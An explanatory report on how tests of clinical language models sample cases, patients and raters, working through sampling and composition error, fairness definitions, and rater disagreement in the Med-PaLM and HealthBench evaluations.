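# Whether tests of clinical language models represent the patients they will serve

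## Why it matters who is in a medical AI test

A clinical language model is a large language model (a program that has learned to write from enormous amounts of text) used to answer health questions, advise patients or support clinicians. Some are general-purpose chatbots, while companies or hospitals build others only for medicine. Validation means testing whether a model performs well enough for a stated use in a stated group of people. That group, called the target population, is the patients or users the model will serve and to whom the testers want the results to apply.

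No test covers the whole target population, so testers choose a sample of cases, people and judges, then treat the score as if it held for everyone else. This is sound when the sample is representative, meaning that it matches the target population, directly or after weighting, on the characteristics that affect the result. Many characteristics affect the result in medicine. Age changes which diseases are likely, language changes how people describe pain, and a rural clinic without a scanner needs different advice from a teaching hospital. A model can therefore score well in a test and still do badly with patients or clinics unlike those tested.

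### Kinds of validation

The easiest way to validate a clinical language model is to test it on exam questions. MedQA, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. A script compares the model's choices with the answer key, and the score is the percentage correct. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring method is called a benchmark, and it makes models easy to compare. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, describe exam benchmarks as an early signal that captures factual recall more than usefulness in practice. They also warn that a public benchmark's questions can end up in the training text of later models, a problem called contamination, so a good score may partly reflect memory.

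A vignette is a short written description of an invented or anonymised patient, such as a 58-year-old man with two hours of chest pain. The model has to give a diagnosis or rate how urgently he needs care. This is closer to medical practice than a quiz is, but someone has already chosen which symptoms to include, whereas a real patient may not mention the chest pain until the end.

Open questions have many acceptable answers, so testers often ask a panel of raters to judge the model's responses. The raters may give an overall mark or use a checklist of rubric criteria, each of which a response either meets or does not. Because human rating is slow, many testers now use an automated grader, a second language model that scores the responses. McKinney and colleagues advise checking a sample of its grades against human ones, using the agreement between humans as the standard for comparison. They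 also advise choosing a grader from a different family than the models under test, since models can be strongly biased toward output from their own family.

In a user study, people outside the research team converse with the model, and the researchers measure what those people conclude or decide to do. A cheaper substitute is a simulated patient, a language model that plays the patient from a script. McKinney and colleagues note that simulated users typically need their own validation.

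Clinic studies come last and involve people who are receiving care. Researchers may begin with the records of past patients, then run the model on current patients without showing clinicians its output, and finally compare it with routine care in a randomised trial. Only the trial can show whether patients fare better with the model than without it. Even in a trial, it is hard to choose which outcome to measure. Deaths matter most to patients, but so many things affect them that a model's contribution is hard to isolate.

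Tests of clinical language models can easily become narrower as they become more realistic. An exam benchmark can hold thousands of questions from dozens of specialties, whereas a clinic study needs staff, consent and a willing hospital, and usually includes a modest number of patients from one place.

### The cases, the patients and the raters

Every validation uses a sample of cases, a sample of patients or users, and a sample of raters. The people are easy to overlook in an exam benchmark, because the question writer invented the patients and the raters are whoever settled the answer key.

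Test cases cover a narrow range when experts write them from what they know. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, a study of how to build vignettes from real triage records, points out that expert-written sets are usually too small to cover the range of complaints that patients bring. Other researchers convert real cases into vignettes, which helps, but they rarely check whether the resulting set matches the population's demographics or the frequency of its symptoms. Drawing cases at random yields many similar, common complaints and may leave out rare but fatal conditions. Textbook presentations are also easier than the ambiguous ones common in daily practice. McKinney and colleagues suggest taking every patient in order of arrival, so that nobody can select the clear-cut cases.

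Tests end up with a narrow range of patients mostly because of geography and convenience. Developers who build a system at one hospital tend to test it there, and the system may have adapted to that hospital's habits of note-taking and referral as much as to medicine. The primer recommends testing at other sites and analysing results separately for subgroups, which are parts of the target population defined by characteristics such as age group, sex, race and ethnicity. An average across all patients can hide a large gap between subgroups.

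The panels that rate language models' medical answers are usually small and drawn from a single specialty. The scoping review *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* examined 71 studies, published up to July 2025, in which people judged a model's answers. The panel had five members or fewer in 47 of them, including 22 with only one or two. In 51 studies, every panel member was a clinician from the same specialty. Only nine mixed clinicians with anyone else, such as patients, students or laypeople. None of the studies came from Africa or South America, though the reviewers read only English-language papers, which will explain some of that gap. Panels have been small since this research began. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* reviewed 142 articles from the first nine months of 2023 and found that about half of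 the studies with professional raters had exactly two, and that most asked the model 50 questions or fewer.

### Composition error and sampling error

A narrow sample can mislead in two separate ways. Composition error arises when the sample has the wrong mix of people. Sampling error arises when it has too few of them, so that chance moves the result. An invented model shows both. Suppose it gives correct advice to 92% of adults under 65 and to 78% of adults aged 65 and over. Its overall score is the average of those two figures, weighted by each group's share of the sample. For a test in which 5% of the patients are older, and for a clinic in which 40% are, the sums are:

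- Test: 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 78% = 91.3%
- Clinic: 0.60 × 92% + 0.40 × 78% = 86.4%

The model is the same in both lines. The 4.9-point difference equals the shortfall of older patients in the test (35 percentage points) multiplied by the gap between the groups (14 points). If the model served both groups equally well, the mix would not matter, so a representative sample has to match only on characteristics that affect the result. A larger test would not remove the difference, because a million patients in the same proportions would still give 91.3%.

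Now suppose that the test had 1,000 patients, 50 of them older, and that the model advised 39 of those 50 correctly. That is 78%, but another 50 older patients might have produced 70% or 85%. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the proportion correct and n the number of patients, each an independent draw from the group. With p = 0.78 and n = 50 the margin is about 11.5 points either way, so the interval runs from 66.5% to 89.5%. At the top of that range the model is nearly as good for older patients as for younger ones; at the bottom it misadvises one in three. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients.

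The overall score of 91.3%, by contrast, has a margin of only 1.7 points because it draws on all 1,000 patients. The clinic's true figure of 86.4% lies outside the resulting interval of 89.6% to 93.0%, though a reader may well think the interval settles the matter. The arithmetic is correct. As McKinney and colleagues explain, a 95% interval means that if researchers repeated the study in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Repeating the study in the same way includes using the same lopsided mix of patients, so the true value here is the one for a population with 5% older patients.

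Testers who know the clinic's age structure can correct the mix afterwards by weighting the two subgroup results in the clinic's proportions. This gives the right estimate, 86.4%, but its margin of error grows to about 4.7 points because 40% of the estimate now depends on 50 people. Oversampling is better. Testers deliberately include more older patients than their share of the clinic, then weight the results back to the clinic's proportions. Neither method works for a subgroup with no members in the test, or for a characteristic that nobody recorded.

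Both errors also affect cases and raters. Three cardiologists are the wrong mix to judge advice about childhood asthma, and too few to show how much doctors in general would disagree about it.

### Two meanings of fairness

Fairness can mean equal performance, where a model is as accurate, safe or useful for one subgroup as for another. The 14-point gap in the example is unfair in this sense. Testers measure equal performance by comparing results across subgroups, which requires enough members of each.

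In the other sense, a model is fair if its advice stays the same when only an irrelevant demographic detail changes. The demographic-swap test checks this by presenting the same case twice, for instance once with a man and once with a woman, and comparing the answers. *Beyond Accuracy (2026)*, a study of such tests in medicine, traces them to the principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. It adds that comparing the final answers is not enough, since a model can keep its diagnosis while adding an assumption about the patient's lifestyle or reliability to its explanation. Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, list both paired prompts and accuracy gaps between groups as ways to measure fairness, and readers could easily take the two as interchangeable.

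A model that gives everyone the same advice may perform worse for some groups, because some demographic details properly change the advice. A woman of 30 with sudden pain low in the abdomen may have an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can be fatal, so a doctor will want a pregnancy test that a man with the same pain would not need. A model that gave both of them identical advice would pass a careless swap test, which changes the patient's sex and expects the same answer, but it would miss ectopic pregnancies and so perform worse for women. Advice can also depend improperly on demographic details when performance is equal across groups. Suppose a model gives wrong advice to 10% of rich patients and 10% of poor ones. If its errors send the rich to hospital needlessly and tell the poor to stay at home when they are in danger, its advice depends on income even though it is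 right for 90% of each group.

Research on medical images supports the first half of this argument. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness (2026)* analysed what happens when developers force a model's internal representation of an image to look the same across demographic groups. When a disease is more common in one group than in another, this removes useful information and makes the model worse. A model is called counterfactually fair if its output stays the same when the patient's group is swapped, but according to the study, that swap is hard to define for a medical image. In a written vignette, it is easy to change the word that names the group, though the rest of the text stays the same. A swap test therefore cannot reveal that a model serves a subgroup badly because its members describe their symptoms differently or tend to have different diseases.

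In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) examined 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rested on the idea that a fair model ignores group differences. Their alternative benchmark has 16,000 questions, mostly on matters such as law, religion and employment. Half call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them alike. One score measures how often a model recognises a difference that matters, and the other measures whether it draws distinctions only where it should. Across ten models, methods meant to reduce bias sometimes made them worse at recognising real differences. The results are limited evidence about medicine, but the same design would be useful there. A clinical swap test needs some cases in which the swapped detail should change the advice and others in which it should not. Clinicians have to decide which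 cases are which, so the make-up of the panel matters here too.

### What published evaluations have tested

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review in the medical journal *JAMA*, covered 519 studies published between 1 January 2022 and 19 February 2024. Only 5% used real patient care data. The most common task, in 44.5% of studies, was assessing medical knowledge, for instance with licensing exam questions, while 3.3% looked at conversation. Nearly all (95.4%) measured accuracy, but only 15.8% measured fairness, bias and toxicity. The review counted those three topics together, so the share that measured fairness alone may be smaller. The reviewers sorted the studies by keyword search, so they may also have missed some subgroup analyses deep inside a paper.

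Those figures are now out of date, and the use of real data has grown. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (about 23%) used real-world patient data, while the rest used simulated scenarios (1,857) or exam-style tasks (1,704). The size of the rise is uncertain because the two reviews applied different search rules and a language model assisted with the later one. The new level is plausible, though, because *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found a similar share in a single specialty, with 24.1% of 187 studies using real patient data. Another quarter described their sources too vaguely to classify, and only 12.8% had tested a model in more than one language.

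Chen and colleagues found only 19 prospective randomised trials among the studies with real patient data, and at least a quarter of all the studies had a sample smaller than 30. If a model is correct for 78% of 30 patients, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points for the whole sample, and usually larger for subgroups.

The newer evidence on fairness is harder to interpret. In *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to June 2025 and found 278 studies that explicitly assessed bias and 757 otherwise eligible studies that did not. That is about 27%, well above the *JAMA* figure, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because the review counted any explicit bias assessment and included preprints. Its rates for individual specialties are much lower: 11.7% in psychiatry, 9.8% in oncology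 and 6.5% in radiology.

Even studies that use real patient data may not examine who the patients were. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* reviewed 40 studies of models that worked on clinical text about children. Newborns and sixteen-year-olds need quite different care, but only two of the 40 studies included a subgroup analysis, and one assessed fairness across patient subgroups.

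## Med-PaLM: nine clinicians, then three groups of raters

Google's researchers evaluated their medical model Med-PaLM with a small panel of raters in 2023, then had much more varied groups rate its successor, Med-PaLM 2, in 2024. Both models are long out of date, but the evaluations are still useful because they show how much a result can depend on who does the rating.

### One clinician per answer

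Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, drew 140 questions at random from three collections of health questions from the public. A hundred were common search-engine queries, such as whether blood in phlegm is serious. Med-PaLM, Flan-PaLM (the general-purpose model Google built it from) and a panel of clinicians all answered every question. Nine other clinicians then rated the answers without knowing where they came from. The nine worked in the USA, the UK and India and had experience in paediatrics, surgery, internal medicine and primary care. Each answer was rated by only one of the nine.

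Med-PaLM did well on most items. The raters found 92.6% of its answers in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of the clinicians' answers and 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's. They thought 5.9% of its answers could lead to harm, compared with 5.7% of the clinicians'. But they found inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers and 1.4% of the clinicians'. Five lay people, all in India, also rated the answers, again with one person per answer. They called 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful, compared with 91.1% of the clinicians'.

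The clinicians' 12-item form included one item on bias, a yes-or-no question about whether the answer contained anything inapplicable or inaccurate for a particular patient group. The raters said yes for 0.8% of Med-PaLM's answers, 1.4% of those written by clinicians and 7.9% of Flan-PaLM's. With 140 questions, 0.8% is about one answer and 1.4% is two, so the test gave no real evidence that Med-PaLM was less biased than doctors. Singhal and colleagues also noted that most of the questions implied nothing about the patient's demographic group, which left few chances for bias to appear.

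### What resampling the questions leaves out

The researchers used the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in these percentages. A computer draws 140 of the rated answers at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the percentage. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If raters flag one of the 140 answers for bias, the interval runs from 0% to about 2%.

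This shows how much the result might have changed with other questions of the same kind, but not with other clinicians, because each answer keeps its original rating in every resample. If all nine clinicians tended to overlook stereotypes, all 1,000 recalculated percentages would reflect that tendency.

A simple model shows the size of the problem. Suppose that nine clinicians divide 140 answers about equally among themselves. The variance of the overall percentage, which is the square of its standard error, is then roughly

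variance = B²/9 + W²/140

where B is how much clinicians differ in their readiness to flag an answer, and W is the variation that remains among answers rated by the same clinician. The bootstrap in effect divides both terms by 140, as if a new clinician had rated every answer.

In an invented example, the average clinician flags 20% of answers, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between clinicians. The bootstrap gives a margin of error of about 6.6 points, but the true margin is about 9.2. If the same nine clinicians rated 14,000 answers, the bootstrap margin would shrink to 0.7 points, but the true margin would still be about 6.6, and reducing it much further would require more clinicians.

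Because each answer had only one rater, nobody could measure how often two clinicians would have agreed, either. While drafting the instructions, the team had three clinicians rate trial answers and revised the wording until the clinicians' approaches converged. That probably made the later ratings more consistent, though consistent raters can all miss the same problems. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that their pool of raters was limited and recommended a much larger and deliberately diverse one.

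### Six kinds of bias and 282 raters

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, took up that recommendation with Med-PaLM 2. Several of them had worked on the 2023 study. They consulted nine US experts on fairness in technology, held focus groups with five physicians and read through the model's failures. They then replaced the single yes-or-no item with six dimensions of bias:

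- The answer is inaccurate for some groups, for example because it states that young people are not at risk of joint conditions.
- It leaves out some groups' experiences, as when advice on incontinence covers only women who have given birth.
- It uses stereotypes.
- It ignores causes outside a person's control, such as poor access to diagnosis when a group's cancers are found late.
- It accepts a prejudiced premise in the question.
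- It could deprive some groups of care, resources or information, for instance by giving them a worse answer about malaria.

Raters applied these dimensions in three rubrics. In the independent rubric, they read one answer and reported no, minor or significant bias. In the pairwise rubric, they compared two answers to the same question and chose the more biased one or declared a tie. The counterfactual rubric is a demographic-swap test that also covers changes of location. Raters first said whether the ideal answers to the paired questions should differ, then judged the actual answers.

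The researchers also released EquityMedQA, seven sets of adversarial questions, which are designed to provoke biased answers, with 4,619 items in all. One set covers tropical diseases, another covers health inequalities in the USA, and a third has many questions with offensive or false premises. The largest set holds 3,558 questions that Med-PaLM 2 generated as variations on questions it had answered badly. The raters worked on a sample of 661 of those.

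The 282 raters belonged to three groups. The 11 physicians came from the pool that had rated Med-PaLM, worked in the USA, the UK and India, and had between six and 20 years of practice after specialist training. The nine health equity experts came from the same three countries and had an advanced degree plus research or practice in health equity. Their fields included social work, epidemiology and public health, and five also had medical training. The 262 consumers had no professional training in medicine or health equity. A survey company recruited them in the USA to match the population by age, race and ethnicity. The study produced 17,099 ratings, but the consumers supplied only 786, three each.

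### How the groups differed

All three groups used the independent rubric to rate answers to 240 questions, the 140 from the 2023 study and 100 adversarial ones. At least three people in each group were meant to rate each answer.

| Rater group | People | Ratings that reported bias | Answers flagged by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 11 | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Health equity experts | 9 | 22.0% | 8.0% |
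| Consumers | 262 | 42.9% | 21.0% |

The equity experts reported bias almost three times as often as the physicians did, and the consumers more than five times as often. The confidence intervals for the physicians (6.0% to 9.8%) and the equity experts (19.1% to 25.0%) are far apart.

Equity experts were not consistently stricter than physicians. Across the EquityMedQA sets, the two groups reported bias at similar rates, with physicians reporting it in 14.1% of answers and equity experts in 12.6%. On ordinary search-engine questions, physicians reported more bias than equity experts, whose rate was 3.0%. Groups with similar totals can still have different concerns. On the questions about US health inequalities, for example, equity experts more often found answers inaccurate for some groups or insufficiently inclusive.

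Individual raters may explain some of this inconsistency. One physician rated 96 items and another rated 3,006, while the equity experts each rated between 39 and 2,783. In such small groups, one unusually strict or lenient person who rates many items can shift the group's rate. The published intervals do not account for this because Pfohl and colleagues, like Singhal and colleagues, resampled answers or ratings but never raters.

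The choice of panel also affected how much less biased Med-PaLM 2 appeared than the older model. Physicians who compared the two models' answers to search-engine questions rated the new model's answer less biased in 2.9% of cases and the older model's in 1.1%, and called nearly all the rest ties. The equity experts rated the new model's answer less biased in 19.3% of cases and the older model's in 2.0%.

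Among consumers, reports of bias differed most by age. Pfohl and colleagues found that those aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68.3% of their ratings and those aged 65 or over in 21.7%. A panel of students would therefore judge the same model very differently from a panel of pensioners, which is the composition error described earlier, applied to raters. Black participants reported bias in 58.6% of ratings and white participants in 37.1%. This difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for age and gender, but only 33 participants were Black. The analysis also treated each person's three ratings as separate observations, which probably makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

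### What a vote does to a rare observation

The measured rate of bias depends on the rule for combining each answer's ratings. Pooling counts every rating separately. A majority-vote rule counts an answer as biased only if more than half of its raters report bias, while an any-vote rule requires only one. In the mixed set, the rate of bias reported by physicians fell from 7.8% with pooling to 1.7% with a majority vote. The any-vote rule raised the rates and widened the differences between rater groups, while the majority-vote rule narrowed those differences.

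Majority voting makes sense when most raters can recognise an error and a few make careless mistakes, but it works badly when only a few can recognise the error. Pfohl and colleagues found an example when they tested nine questions that other researchers had written to expose false beliefs about race in medicine. When asked about skin thickness, Med-PaLM 2 replied with the misconception that Black skin tends to be thicker than white skin. Five physicians and five equity experts rated the answer, and only one person in each group reported bias. The older Med-PaLM had said that thickness is unrelated to skin colour. When the equity experts compared the two answers, two of the five judged the false one less biased and only one preferred the older model's answer.

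Two out of ten experts is 20%. If each of five raters has a 20% chance of noticing an error, independently of the others, the chances of catching it are:

- Any vote: 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%
- Majority vote (at least three of five): 10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 6%

Adding more raters of the same kind makes the majority rule worse. With 11 raters, the chance that at least one notices rises to 91%, but the chance that six or more do falls to about 1%.

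The any-vote rule produces more false alarms than the majority rule. Suppose 1,000 answers include 20 with an error of this kind, and each rater wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers. With five raters, the any-vote rule would catch about 13 of the 20 errors but also flag about 222 sound answers. The majority rule would catch about one error and flag about one sound answer. The any-vote rule is therefore better for choosing answers to review more closely than for estimating how often a model is biased.

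Real raters are not fully independent. The nine questions drew partly on research into falsehoods that medical students and junior doctors believe, and people who learned the same falsehood will all miss it. Five raters with similar training may have much less than a 67% chance of catching it, which is a practical reason to mix backgrounds on a panel.

### Whether the panel explains the difference

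The increase from 0.8% in 2023 to 22% or 43% in 2024 can't be attributed entirely to a wider panel, because the model, the questions and the rubric also changed. The 2024 raters looked only for bias, using a list of six kinds, whereas bias had been one of 12 items in 2023.

The new rubric probably had a large effect by itself. Google had previously tested Med-PaLM 2 with a single question about demographic bias. Pfohl and colleagues, using physicians from the same pool, report that their rubrics produced substantially higher rates of bias for the same model on the same collections of questions. Some of the increase may be spurious, because the new form had no separate place to mark an answer as generally poor, and some raters may have marked poor answers as biased.

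The comparison between groups within the 2024 study is fairer, since all of them judged the same answers with the same form. The main difficulty is that people in the same group barely agreed with one another. The physicians' case shows how easy this is to miss. Any two physicians gave the same verdict on whether an answer was biased about 87% of the time, which sounds high. But physicians reported bias in only 7.8% of ratings, so two who flagged answers at random at that rate would already agree about 86% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

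alpha = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.869 − 0.856) / (1 − 0.856) ≈ 0.09

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The equity experts scored 0.12 and the consumers 0.02. Another measure, Randolph's kappa, sets chance agreement at 50% whenever there are two options, and the physicians scored 0.74 on it. Both figures are correct, but a study that published only the kappa would give the impression that physicians largely agreed about which answers were biased.

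With so little agreement, the group averages are much better evidence of how readily each group reports bias than of which answers are biased. Higher rates are not necessarily more accurate. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may have brought a broader range of perspectives, or may have reported bias as a precaution when they lacked the expertise to judge. Differences in effort may also explain the gap, since the typical consumer spent 13 minutes on three answers, while physicians rated hundreds of items at a median of about one minute each.

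The study had no agreed list of which answers were biased that could settle the matter. The nine questions about race come closest, since the researchers knew which false beliefs to look for. On those questions, the professionals missed bias more often than they saw bias that wasn't there, and most also failed to object when Med-PaLM 2 recommended outdated formulas that adjust kidney function by race. This supports the view that the professional panels under-reported bias, at least of this kind. It does not show that the consumers were right, because they never rated those nine questions.

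Future testers could learn more by planting known errors among the answers and recording how often each rater finds them. They could also include sound answers and count the false alarms, to distinguish a perceptive rater from one who flags everything.

### Clinicians, users and communities since 2024

More recent work has compared clinicians with other raters, though rarely on the same answers and the same scale. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close in *ClinAlign*. They asked three physicians to choose the better answer in each of 7,034 pairs of answers to health questions. In most cases, ordinary users had already made the same choice between the two answers. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Physicians agreed with the original users 60% to 64% of the time, only about 6 to 10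 percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. They disagreed among themselves too often for a single physician's choices to be a dependable replacement for the users' choices.

The groups broadly agree on some qualities. The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that patients, clinicians and third parties all tended to rate AI answers at least as empathetic as physicians' answers. Raters need medical knowledge to recognise a missing warning, but not to judge whether a reply sounds kind.

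Other studies gave professionals and lay people different things to judge. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same chatbot answers to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians scored qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay people scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. This division is sensible, but it means the study cannot show whether the two groups would disagree about any one quality. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice on type 2 diabetes, patients and physicians did not rate the same answers. Patients gave their highest marks for convenience and accessibility, while physicians worried about omitted warnings. The researchers attribute this difference to patients comparing the AI with having no information and physicians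 comparing it with adequate care.

Lay people also differ in their standards. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, found that education affected which chatbot's advice people considered legitimate. Participants repeatedly took advice to rest as a failure to treat the patient, and one asked why anyone would miss work to see a doctor who prescribed nothing. Lay raters can therefore give low ratings to medically sound advice. Those ratings are still useful, because people may ignore advice that they do not accept as care.

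Recruiting raters from the community does not guarantee a representative panel. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, worked with five Indian civil-society organisations to design a test in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Local people wrote the health questions and rated the answers, drawing on their own experience of family pressure, stigma and scarce resources. There were only 15 of them, aged 19 to 36. All but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. Older people and those with little schooling, who may need different advice or simpler language, had no direct say in the ratings. The study compared these raters with automated graders, not clinicians, so it cannot show where local people and doctors would disagree.

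Two mental health studies suggest that clinicians' agreement depends heavily on the task. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five aspects of how a chatbot handled suicide risk, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses and reached only 0.087 to 0.295 on a similar scale, despite extensive joint preparation. Suicide risk is a narrower subject with more settled ideas of good practice, which may explain much of the difference.

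The psychiatric study attributes the disagreement to principled differences about good care and rules out random noise. That may be right, but each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the ratings alone cannot show whether they would give the same score again. Asking each psychiatrist to repeat a few dozen ratings some weeks later would help settle this.

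## HealthBench: physician disagreement and the move to Japan

The Med-PaLM results depended heavily on who did the rating, and one response is to recruit many more doctors from many more places. OpenAI did this for HealthBench, a benchmark it released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, each ending in a user's message that the model has to answer. According to OpenAI, the checklists for judging the answers were written by 262 physicians who between them have practised in 60 countries. Other researchers have since used the benchmark to measure how often physicians disagree and to test whether their criteria still work in Japan.

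### How HealthBench computes a score

Every conversation has its own rubric. A criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something a good answer should contain, and as little as −10 if it describes an error or a danger. An automated grader reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, give the rule for one conversation:

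score = total points of the criteria met / total points of all positive criteria

Suppose that a user reports chest pain, and that the rubric has these four criteria, invented for illustration:

- +9: tells the user to call the emergency number
- +6: tells the user not to drive to hospital
- +5: asks whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw
- −8: suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes

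The positive points add up to 20. An answer that meets the first two criteria scores 15/20 = 0.75. If it also suggests waiting, it scores (15 − 8)/20 = 0.35. An answer that only suggests waiting scores −8/20 = −0.4. The model's overall score is the average across conversations, clipped to between 0 and 1.

Physicians influence this score before grading starts, because they decide what the rubric includes and how many points each item is worth. An answer loses no points for leaving out advice that the physicians did not think of.

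### What a large panel solves

One strict or lenient physician affects a panel of 262 much less than a panel of nine. The larger panel can also cover more specialties and health systems. But the physicians divided the work, so the rubric for any one conversation reflects the knowledge of only a few of them.

Using a large panel does not reconcile its members' opinions either. Hisada and colleagues found contradictions that arose when OpenAI merged several physicians' criteria into one rubric. In one conversation, a breastfeeding woman who takes the antidepressant sertraline asks how to feel less groggy. One criterion deducts 10 points for recommending that she skip or split a dose without first advising her to consult her psychiatrist. Another awards 7 points for suggesting that she might split or skip a dose if fatigue builds up, so the same advice could meet both criteria. Each criterion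 may be defensible, but somebody has to choose between them, and recruiting more physicians to write criteria makes such conflicts more likely.

### How often physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses physicians' verdicts on models' responses in HealthBench. Of the 262 physicians, 186 read responses and marked criteria as met or not met, giving 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. Of these cases, 94.1% had verdicts from exactly two physicians, and the rest had up to five. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

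The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two random verdicts at that rate would differ in about 35% of cases. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.36, much higher than the 0.09 among physicians who looked for bias in Med-PaLM 2's answers. Physicians probably find it easier to agree on a specific criterion than on a general question about bias.

To see where the variation comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas coded each verdict as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and fitted a model of this form:

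verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

A physician's leniency is how far their verdicts tend to be above or below the average, and a criterion's easiness is how far verdicts on that criterion tend to be above or below it. The remainder is whatever the first three terms leave unexplained. The model estimates how much each term varies.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
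|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Knowing which physician gave a verdict therefore barely helps to predict it, while knowing the criterion helps somewhat more. The physician variance of 0.0043 means that physicians' rates of marking criteria as met have a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. A large panel reduces the error that these differences in leniency add to the overall rate. If nine physicians shared the grading equally, differences in leniency alone would give the overall rate a margin of error of about 4.3 points. With 186 physicians, that margin falls to about 0.9 points.

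The remainder is harder to interpret. Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of it as inconsistency among physicians, which overstates that inconsistency because their model has no term for the response. If one response tells the user to call an ambulance and another does not, all physicians may rightly mark the first as meeting the criterion and the second as failing it. That difference also ends up in the remainder, even though the physicians agree.

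The disagreement rate allows a rough correction to the 81.8% figure. When two physicians judge the same response, the variance between their verdicts is half the proportion of pairs that disagree, or about 0.11. Subtracting the physician component leaves roughly 0.106 for disagreement over particular cases. That is a little under 60% of the total variance, and still by far the largest component. The other 23 percentage points or so of the 81.8% come from differences between responses that physicians recognise in the same way.

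### Missing context and real uncertainty

Borgohain and Mariathas tested many explanations for the disagreement, and most explained little. Leaving out the verdicts of seven unusually strict, lenient or inconsistent physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. They found no clear differences between medical specialties after adjusting for the number of comparisons. A statistical model based on the wording and length of the texts predicted which cases would divide physicians only slightly better than chance.

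Missing information did make a difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some HealthBench conversations according to whether the right answer was uncertain, and why. Sometimes the user had left out something important or phrased the question ambiguously, so that a further question could settle the matter. In other conversations, medicine itself had no firm answer. Across 8,526 cases, the disagreement rates were:

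- No uncertainty: 13.2%
- Only real medical uncertainty: 13.4%
- Missing context or ambiguous wording: 28.0%

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when context was missing (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06). Real medical uncertainty multiplied the odds by 1.01 (interval 0.82 to 1.25), so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

This makes sense if physicians fill gaps with the patients they know. Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever without giving the child's age. A doctor who pictures a newborn will want an urgent referral, while one who pictures a healthy eight-year-old may accept advice about fluids and rest. When the facts about the patient are complete but the evidence is uncertain, both doctors can agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty.

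The result is a correlation, though, and the comparison did not control for the criterion. Criteria about whether the model should ask for more context drew the most disagreement of any type (30.0%), and they probably appear more often in conversations that lack context. Some of the gap may come from the criteria rather than the missing facts. The labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even if the cases were better written.

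### What anonymous verdicts cannot show

None of this shows whether doctors from different countries judge differently. The released data include the conversation, the response, the criterion and an anonymous physician number for each verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the topics that person had graded, and they describe no field for country, language or place of training.

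The 2.4% share for physicians measures only general leniency, so it does not settle the question either. Suppose half the doctors mark 90% of criteria about referral as met and 60% of criteria about medication, while the other half do the reverse. If each doctor grades equal numbers of both, everyone averages 75%, and the physician component is zero despite a large difference between the groups. Something similar may be happening in the real data. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for each combination of physician and criterion, it accounted for more than half of the 15.8% share previously attributed to the criterion. That would make physicians' reactions to particular criteria about three times as important as their general leniency.

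Most disagreements are one against one because there are only two verdicts per case, so nobody can tell whether one doctor has an unusual opinion or the profession is evenly split. Some of the disagreement may also come from physicians judging inconsistently, which can't be checked because no physician judged the same case twice. OpenAI could make the data much more informative by adding a broad region to each physician's number. Researchers could then check whether two doctors from the same region disagree less often than two from different regions, even with two verdicts per case.

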